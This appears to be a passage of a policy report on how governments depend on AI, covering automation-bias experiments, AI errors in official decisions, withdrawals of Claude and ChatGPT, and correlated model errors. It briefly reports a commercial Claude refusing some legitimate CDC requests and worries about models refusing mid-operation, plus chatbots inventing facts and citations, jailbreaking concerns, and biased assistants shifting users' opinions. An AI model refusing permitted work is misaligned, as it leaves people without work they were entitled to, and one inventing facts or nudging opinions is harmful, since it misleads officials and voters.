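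*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a similar difference between future army officers and the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, identified a target in an imaginary military scenario. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task, the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what its advice warranted.

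Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The public sample came from an earlier survey in nine countries, so nationality and timing could also matter. The cadets also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably helped them resist it, whereas an official who opens a finished AI draft has not committed to an answer beforehand.

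Rejecting good advice can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found both mistakes in the same people. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers were not officials, but they work with the same rules. Each answered 45 difficult questions about those rules, some alone and others with suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance at levels from 53% to 100%.

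| Chatbot suggestions | Questions that caseworkers answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53% to 73% accurate | 57% |
| 80% to 93% accurate | 73% |
| 96% to 100% accurate | 76% |

Caseworkers did badly on these questions without help, so even a poor chatbot improved their overall scores. But on the questions they found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. If 75% of caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly without help, only about 25% would after seeing a wrong suggestion.

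The same group also ignored a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct were right 65% of the time, compared with 22% for those without one. They would have scored 100% by copying its answers. So they had trouble telling the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, rather than simply trusting it too much or too little. Telling them apart requires the knowledge the chatbot was supposed to supply.

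The test was artificial in some ways. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot, in which use tended to decline over time, which suggests that the caseworkers were not forming much of a habit.

An assistant can also make checking easier. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed lawsuits in which the defendant had not responded, to see whether the claimant had met the legal requirements for winning automatically. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the documents were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one, and finished most checks 24% to 34% faster. The task suited this kind of help because reviewers could find the answer for each requirement in the file,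 whereas a forecast of pension spending in 2050 can't be checked that way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. This fits Niu's explanation of why officials sign drafts without checking, and suggests that making corrections easy may help as much as telling people to be vigilant.

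None of these experiments tested senior officials on a policy question with no agreed answer. The OECD has warned that civil servants who use AI to design policy may develop automation bias or selective adherence, and says more research is needed. The best guess from the existing studies is that experienced officials will catch most bad advice in their own field but be much less reliable outside it. Many officials spend a good part of their careers outside their own field because ministries move generalists between subjects every few years.

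### Errors that reached official decisions

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed a web search. In January 2026 he corrected himself, saying the error had come from Microsoft Copilot.

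Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the case for the Home Secretary. He criticised several inaccuracies in the force's evidence, including the invented match, and concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for support for a ban it already favoured. Copilot supplied a false fact to people who were inclined to believe it, but it did not cause the ban. Nobody looked up the fixture, though this would have taken only a few minutes. That resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiments more than blind trust in a machine.

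Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained a quotation falsely attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

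If the department was right, the errors damaged the report's credibility but changed no decision. It is still a little worrying that the findings could stand without some of their supporting references, because this suggests they had never depended much on them. In both cases, an outsider could find a specific false claim and check it. Outsiders would have had far more trouble noticing that an AI-written briefing citing only real sources had left out the best argument against its recommendation.

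Neither case shows a government handing a decision to AI. Albania appeared to do so in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a virtual assistant, Diella, as a minister to handle public procurement, but the decree made Rama responsible for Diella's operation. Diella's title is therefore weak evidence of who chooses the winning bids, which depends on how often officials overrule its recommendations.

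The most dramatic claim about AI and government decisions, that a chatbot supplied the formula for the Trump administration's April 2025 tariffs, remains unproven. The administration announced tariffs on most of the world, and observers soon worked out how it had calculated them. For each country, it divided the American trade deficit in goods with that country by the value of American goods imports from it, then halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. If a country sold the United States $100 million of goods and bought $20 million, the deficit was $80 million and the tariff 40%. Several chatbots gave much the same formula when people asked for a simple way to set tariffs that would balance trade.

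AlgorithmWatch repeats the suggestion that the administration took the formula from a chatbot, but calls it "admittedly unprovable". The resemblance is weak evidence, because dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest calculation for the purpose, and officials and chatbots could easily have arrived at it separately. The US Trade Representative published an economic justification for the formula that did not mention AI. The chatbots also warned that the method was crude and risky, so officials who copied it would have had to ignore those warnings. The officials' working drafts and any prompts could settle the question, but the administration has not published them.

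## What happened when access to AI was withdrawn

Governments have cut off widely used AI tools at least three times, which gives some idea of how much people depended on them. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for four weeks in 2023. In March 2026 the Pentagon told its staff and contractors to remove Claude within six months, and that June an American export order made Anthropic's two most capable models unavailable to all customers for 19 days. People coped better than many had feared, but each time they could switch to another AI tool. The three cases are therefore better evidence of attachment to one product than of whether people can still work without AI.

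### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

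The ban let economists compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where many developers store and share code. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on developers' output. Less experienced developers produced more for a short time, while experienced ones got less routine work done. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, a study of the June 2026 withdrawal, Hua (2026) cites their paper as evidence that losing ChatGPT did not change experienced developers' overall output.

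*Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ban. It compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised output by 6.4%. Novices gained the most, whereas in the other paper they did better without ChatGPT.

The two papers used different developers, comparison countries and measures of work, and the ban was short enough for these choices to matter. It covered about 18 Italian working days, so a 6.4% gap equals just over one day's work. 25 April was a public holiday in Italy but not in France, and Good Friday was a public holiday in Portugal but not in Italy. Careful researchers allow for holidays, but even a small discrepancy could create or hide a gap of this size.

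The estimated loss also depends on the period measured. In an earlier draft, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people looked for ways around the block. That is equivalent to losing one full day's output, or nearly 6% over the whole ban, but a researcher who looked only at the third week could have found no loss. In a later version, which covered many more developers, they did not find such a large drop, so the dip may have been partly noise.

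Neither paper had data on which developers had been using ChatGPT. If a fifth of Italian developers used it in March 2023 and half of them bypassed the block with a virtual private network, only one developer in ten lost access. For average output to fall by 6.4%, the output of those developers would have had to fall by 64%, which is hard to believe. On the same assumptions, a 10% loss among them would lower average output by only 1%, which could easily go undetected. The 6.4% therefore looks too high unless far more developers used ChatGPT than assumed here, but finding no effect does not mean that nobody lost much.

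No study of the ban could have found deskilling, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, remained available in Italy throughout.

### The order to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's withdrawal was a harder test because Claude was already part of its classified systems. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use of Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

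At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Each threat makes sense if the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace and resented that, though it is odd to make both.

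Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed six months for agencies that used them more deeply, such as the Pentagon. A memo of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 1 September.

Civilian agencies mostly cut access within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This suggests that the department did not know how much of its work relied on Claude, which would have been more useful to find out before the order. The president's two timetables reflect a practical difference between agencies. An agency whose staff open a chatbot in a browser can block its web address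 in an afternoon, while one that has built software around a model has to find and replace each connection.

### Why swapping the model was the easy part

A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told *Scientific American* that it was "simple to swap out the models". The magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains why this was plausible. The military mostly used Claude as a chatbot on top of existing software to summarise intelligence. Claude could not fire a weapon or trigger any other physical action. In principle, a different model could read the same documents through the same software.

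The work around the model was slower. Staff had to disconnect Claude from one system at a time, and its replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified material. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the West Point study of cadets, said even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

Users also had to unlearn habits they had formed with Claude. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that automation bias would be somewhat higher early in the transition, because people would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

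An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Claude makes ten errors per hundred reports, eight in dates and two in place names. Analysts have learned to check the dates, so they catch 90% of the date errors but only 20% of the name errors, and miss 2.4 errors per hundred reports. A new model also makes ten errors, but two are in dates and eight in names. Until the analysts change their habits, they will miss 6.6 errors, nearly three times as many, even though the new model is as accurate as Claude. Heavy users have the most to relearn because they knew Claude's weaknesses best.

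### Resistance inside the Pentagon

Many users did not want to switch. In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times, staff, former officials and contractors said they considered Claude better than the alternatives. One contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also complained that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave different answers to the same question.

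Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gives military users intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets, had many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Other developers stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One official said that people had gone back to doing some of this searching in Microsoft Excel.

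Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

Delay of this kind can be a sensible bet, even if it looks like habit. Suppose an office needs 15 days to rebuild its workflows and sees an even chance of a settlement. Starting at once takes 15 days of work, while waiting until the last month takes an expected 7.5, because the office then does the work only if there is no settlement. Even an office with no attachment to Claude would wait if nobody punished it for doing so. But if many offices make the same bet, they all need the same security reviewers in the last month.

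Most of these people spoke anonymously, and contractors have an interest in describing their systems as hard to replace. The complaints were mainly about losing the best tool and the work people had put into it. Nobody in the report said that staff could no longer do the job without AI, and the return to Excel suggests that at least some could, though slowly.

### What had happened by the deadline

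The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline to stop using Anthropic's products by about a month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told journalists on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He expected to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). That article attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, but early October is only a little over a month after the deadline.

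Some parts of the military had tried to move faster. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. According to the headline, this was earlier than the Pentagon's deadline, but the 180-day period in the March memo ended on the same day.

Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 that Saunders had predicted. Michael said all the work on Maven, one of the systems people had expected to be hardest to change, had moved "months ago". Saunders may have been estimating the time needed to replace a whole system, whereas Palantir needed to replace only a model and the parts built around it. The Pentagon may also have hurried the security reviews. Because it can order its own reviewers to hurry, its experience is probably a poor guide to how long a small country's health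 service would take.

Michael and Palantir both said the move had gone well. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael led the dispute with Anthropic, and Palantir sells Maven, so neither had much reason to mention problems. The Pentagon has not published error rates, processing times or anything else that would let outsiders check these claims.

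One official, who paid for Claude at home, gave Vincent a less positive account. The official could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference on the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Adding Claude to GenAI.mil without those features might not have helped much.

The courts did little to stop the phase-out, mainly because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended one designation early in the case and ruled on 27 August that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation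 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michael therefore still called the company a supply chain risk in early September, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

The appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The department might not use Claude again even if Anthropic wins. Even the California judge, who sided with Anthropic on almost everything, said the department could choose any AI supplier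 it liked.

The appeals court took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, while the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Both points can be true, because a developer shapes what a model refuses before delivering it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then fixed the problem. Running a model on their own machines protects customers from a supplier switching it off, but not from limits the developer trained into it.

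### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

Foreign customers had no such protection in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department effectively barred foreign nationals everywhere from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that officials were worried about jailbreaking, which means using prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models shared it.

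The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers, presumably because it could not check the nationality of every user. Both models returned on 1 July.

Britain asked for an exemption, and the American government refused. This refusal is the most worrying detail for countries that rely on a close alliance with the United States, since few are closer to Washington than Britain. At the G7 summit in France that week, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Some European lawmakers also spoke of an American kill switch.

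Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, said that the order exposed Europe's vulnerability and called for more data centres, chip factories and energy supply in the European Union. These would help Europe build its own models, but they would not have kept Fable 5 running, because a European data centre cannot run a model that its American developer has to withdraw.

It is less clear how much governments have changed what they buy. Japan's cabinet plan of July 2026, which warns against relying too much on particular vendors, came out within weeks of the withdrawal. But Japan had other reasons to want domestic models, so the timing alone does not show that the withdrawal influenced the plan. Macron described what France would refuse to buy, but such a refusal is harder to write into a contract than to announce at a summit, because French officials already use foreign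 assistants in their browsers.

The best-documented change in purchasing is at the Pentagon, which now buys from several companies because of its own dispute with Anthropic. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. All the new suppliers are American too, so copying the change would not protect another country's ministry from a US export order.

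### What developers lost when Fable 5 disappeared

Hua used the June withdrawal to measure what the best model was worth to its users. Claude Code can add a line to a developer's work naming the model used. Hua searched GitHub for these lines and found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before it was withdrawn. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, and never used Fable 5.

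Hua's main measure was the merge rate. A developer who wants to change a project submits the new code as a "pull request", and somebody then merges it into the project or doesn't. Hua counted the share merged within seven days and compared periods when Fable 5 was available with the period when it was not. In simplified form, the estimate is

½[(F₁ − F₂) − (C₁ − C₂)] + ½[(F₃ − F₂) − (C₃ − C₂)],

where F is the merge rate of the Fable 5 users and C that of the control group. Period 1 is the three days before the withdrawal, period 2 the withdrawal itself, and period 3 the two weeks after Fable 5 returned. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected everybody, such as a weekend or a slow week on GitHub. The full model also allows for each developer's usual merge rate.

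The developers switched almost at once. Fable 5's share of their submissions fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and 74.6% of submissions during the withdrawal named Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix real software problems, Opus 4.8 had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5. Yet access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers also kept up their pace, opening an average of 4.8 submissions a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was withdrawn and 5.2 after it returned.

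These results are consistent with Fable 5 making no difference, but they do not rule out a useful gain. In the two weeks before its release, the same developers had about 93% of their submissions merged, so any model could add at most about 7 points. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would have more than halved the share of submissions that were not merged. Developers also used Fable 5 for only about half of their submissions, averaged over the two periods when it was available. For a submission that did use it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with a wider interval.

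The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality. In a sample of 2,019 submissions, 95% of those merged were merged by the person who wrote the code, usually within half an hour, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. If Opus 4.8 wrote slightly worse code in ways the developer did not notice, or needed an extra hour of prompting to write the same code, the merge rate would not change.

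The bigger limitation for studying dependence is that the developers had used Fable 5 for only three days. They could hardly have built their routines around it or lost any skill because of it, and the withdrawal returned them to the tools they had used the week before. They also kept the same company, program, accounts and commands, so switching took almost no effort. A programmer who lost every Claude model, or every American model, after two years would be in quite a different position.

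Hua's most interesting figure for tool lock-in may be that Fable 5 accounted for only 26.9% of the developers' submissions once it was available again. That could mean that most of them had found they did not need it, or that they were wary of relying on a model that might be withdrawn again. But Hua had picked these developers because they were using Fable 5 in its first three days, when people try new things, so the earlier 82.3% was bound to be unusually high. The fall therefore probably exaggerates how much they lost interest. Still, anyone who had become strongly attached to Fable 5 would have gone back to using it for most of their work.

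The result does not apply well to Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two models. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter saying the order took away the strongest tools of people who defend computer systems. Nobody has measured what those defenders lost, but a small difference in capability could matter much more in their work than in ordinary programming, because an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed.

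### What people could still use

| Withdrawal | How long it took or lasted | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks | ChatGPT through a virtual private network, or other AI tools |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About seven months to remove | Claude until its removal, then models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | Older Claude models and every rival |

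The cases suggest that tool lock-in is much stronger in organisations than in individuals. Hua's developers changed models within a day, while the Pentagon took seven months and complained a lot. Most of the Pentagon's difficulty came from things that a single developer does not have, such as security approvals and software that colleagues had built around Claude. Switching gets harder as an organisation builds more around a tool. But an order from the top overcame these obstacles, which supports Sydow and colleagues' view that lock-in inside an organisation is a matter of degree.

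These cases provide almost no evidence on whether people lose the ability to work unaided, because nobody had to work without any AI for long. At the Pentagon, reliance on AI in general seems to have grown while staff were removing Claude. One official told Vincent that people on the official's team could not bring a piece of work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. If every team followed that rule, the Pentagon could change suppliers every year and still have nobody who had recently written an assessment without AI. The small experiments described earlier, in which people gave up AI for a few minutes or days, are better evidence on the loss of ability.

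The June withdrawal confirms that dependence on foreign supply is a real risk. Within hours, a foreign government cut off the whole world's access to the best available models, for reasons its allies could not influence, and it refused to make an exception for one of its closest allies. For the only group that anybody has studied, the loss was too small to detect, mainly because the next-best model was still available and nearly as good for their purposes. In Winter-Levy's terms, the "frontier premium" for everyday programming was low in June 2026. That could change if the gap between the best model and the rest widens, or if an order covers the older models too.

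The Pentagon's experience qualifies the argument that a domestic supplier is easier to control. The American government could summon Anthropic's executives, threaten to compel the company under a wartime production law and damage its business, but it could not get Anthropic to drop two restrictions. It then turned to OpenAI, which at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but added protections against surveillance after a public backlash, according to Scientific American. A government that owns no models may find that its domestic suppliers also set limits, partly because they answer to their employees and customers.

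### Access to AI as leverage between states

A government could also threaten to cut off AI in order to extract something from another country, such as a trade concession. Whether the target gives in depends on more than how much it uses AI. Roughly, it should concede if

q × L > K,

where q is the chance that the threat is real, L is what the cut-off would cost the target, and K is what the concession would cost.

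Suppose the concession would cost a country £1 billion and losing all American AI for a year would cost it £10 billion. If its government puts the chance of a cut-off at 5%, the expected loss is £0.5 billion and it refuses. At 15%, the expected loss is £1.5 billion and it has reason to concede. If only the newest models are at stake and losing them would cost £0.2 billion, the government should refuse even if it is certain the threat is real.

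The June withdrawal probably raised other governments' estimate of q, because Washington had cut off its allies once. It may also have lowered their estimate of L for the newest models, since they managed without them. A threat to withhold the latest model should therefore worry allies only a little more than before, while a threat to withhold all models should worry them much more.

The withdrawal was not a test of deliberate coercion, however. Washington said it was acting on security grounds, and the order applied to every foreign country, so no single ally could have avoided it by giving something up. Britain's request for an exemption was the nearest thing to a negotiation, and it got nothing. Governments should perhaps worry less about blackmail than about an American security decision that hits them by accident, because such a decision comes with no demand they could meet or bargain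 over.

Using this leverage also harms the country that has it. American companies lost their best models along with everyone else, and Macron's remark shows how quickly a cut-off gives customers a reason to look for other suppliers. If buyers act on what they say, each use makes the next one less effective.

Future orders might do less harm to Americans, though. The June order led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic had no way to exclude foreigners alone. If AI companies start to verify the nationality or location of their users, perhaps to avoid another such shutdown, Washington could cut off one country without affecting American customers. The threat would then be easier to carry out and so easier to believe. Verification would therefore make access less secure for users outside the United States, even as it made the service more reliable for Americans.

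A country that imports its AI can still have leverage over its suppliers. In 2023 Italy's regulator kept OpenAI out of the Italian market for four weeks, and the company changed how it treated Italian users' data in order to return. Italy could do this partly because few people there needed ChatGPT yet. The same order today would interrupt work in offices, schools and ministries, and a minister would hear complaints within hours. Habitual reliance on AI may therefore limit a country well before any foreign government makes a threat, because its own regulators become less willing to refuse a supplier.

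## How shared reliance affects collective judgement

Relying on the same AI assistant can worsen a group's judgement even if it improves each member's, because members can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. If every official on a committee consults the same assistant, each may be right more often, but they will also tend to be wrong on the same questions. Whether the committee's judgement improves or worsens depends on how accurate the assistant is, how closely the officials follow it and how independent their views were to begin with.

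### Five officials and one assistant

Suppose five officials vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new benefit will cost more than its budget. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Suppose that all five follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each official's accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, but they now all vote the same way, so the majority is right 80% of the time instead of 84%. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the committee would do better with it than without it.

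People usually follow AI less faithfully than that. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. The table shows what would happen if officials did the same, and if the committee used the assistant only to settle close votes.

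| How the committee uses an assistant that is right 80% of the time | Each official is right | The committee is right |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 84% |
| Officials who disagree with it switch a third of the time | 73% | 84% |
| Officials always follow it | 80% | 80% |
| Officials vote first, and it decides only 3–2 votes | 70% | 88% |

The last arrangement does best because it adds the assistant's opinion without replacing anyone else's, assuming the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the officials'.

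*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a similar idea. A person and an AI system judged each case separately, and when they disagreed, a second person decided. When the AI was right, this method was right about 10 percentage points more often than the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice. People who had already chosen an answer accepted correct AI advice 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with it 71% of the time. But the second person rejected wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had already chosen, so the method works best when the AI is rarely wrong.

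Disagreement can also warn officials that an answer may be wrong. When the majority of the five independent officials is wrong, at least one of them has the right answer 98.5% of the time and can ask for another look. When all five follow the assistant and it is wrong, they all give the same wrong answer.

This simple model leaves out a good deal. Real officials are not independent even without AI, since many went to the same universities, read the same briefings and work for the same minister. The more alike they are, the less accurate the committee is without AI, and the less it loses by sharing an assistant. Officials also talk before they vote, and often one senior person decides. Many policy questions have more than two options and no agreed answer. If the assistant drafted the options, they may all be poor, even if the committee chooses well among them.

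### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using different assistants does less to keep officials' judgements independent than one might expect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Part of the difference is probably that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. More worryingly, when both models were more accurate, their wrong answers matched more often, even if different companies had made them.

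In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine models and an r of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model.

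Kohli estimates that people's answers to the same questions were about twice as independent. That estimate probably overstates people's independence, because their answers were judged against their own majority view and were pooled rather than tracked by individual.

One of the most closely correlated pairs was a French model from Mistral and a Chinese model from DeepSeek, with an r of 0.56. By the formula, the two together count as about 1.3 votes. A government that bought both to hedge between suppliers would be well protected if either country cut it off, but much less protected against an error that both models make.

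In law, too, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. However, 17 is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure. Chen also found that a varied panel of models beat a more uniform one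 of the same quality.

### Whether AI makes people think alike

Much of the public worry is that people's ideas will become alike, rather than that they will make the same errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reported that nearly all the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver.

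Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They argue that the original paper's measure counts many answers as alike only because they respond to the same request. On that measure, 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still counted as similar. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. But neither paper collected answers from people, who might also think of rivers.

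Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This is useful for a ministry that wants several distinct options, but only if someone asks the model for them.

Experiments on people are more relevant than similarities between models, which do not necessarily make users similar. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better on average, but those stories were also more alike. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this can happen because people who write with an AI assistant tend to evaluate and develop its suggestions instead of searching their own memories for ideas.

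The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees to diagnose lung cancer from scans. They randomly assigned each trainee to receive AI help during a training workshop, while diagnosing 30 later scans, at both stages or at neither. The trainees worked alone, and the researchers then combined their answers into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority vote.

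| AI help | Individuals right | Committees right | Committees right if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

AI help during diagnosis made individual trainees more accurate and their mistakes more independent of one another. The committees with the most help were more accurate than the AI itself, which was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%). This was possible because the trainees did not simply copy the AI. Those who had its help throughout disagreed with it on 16% of the scans it got right and 66% of those it got wrong.

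This is nearly the opposite of the third row in the committee example, where everyone follows the assistant. One likely reason is that the software marked the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer, so trainees could see when its result was uncertain and look for themselves. Readers of a fluent policy memo have less to check. The researchers had also told the trainees that the software was sometimes wrong and that the final diagnosis was theirs.

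### Assistants that lean one way

A bias in a popular assistant pushes all its users the same way, so it does not cancel out across a large electorate as people's differing prejudices partly do. If half the voters in a referendum use an assistant that persuades one user in twenty to switch from Yes to No, 2.5% of the vote moves, enough to turn a 52–48 win for Yes into a 49.5–50.5 defeat.

Experiments suggest that biased AI assistants can change people's opinions. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes one in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people without AI to write in support of that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

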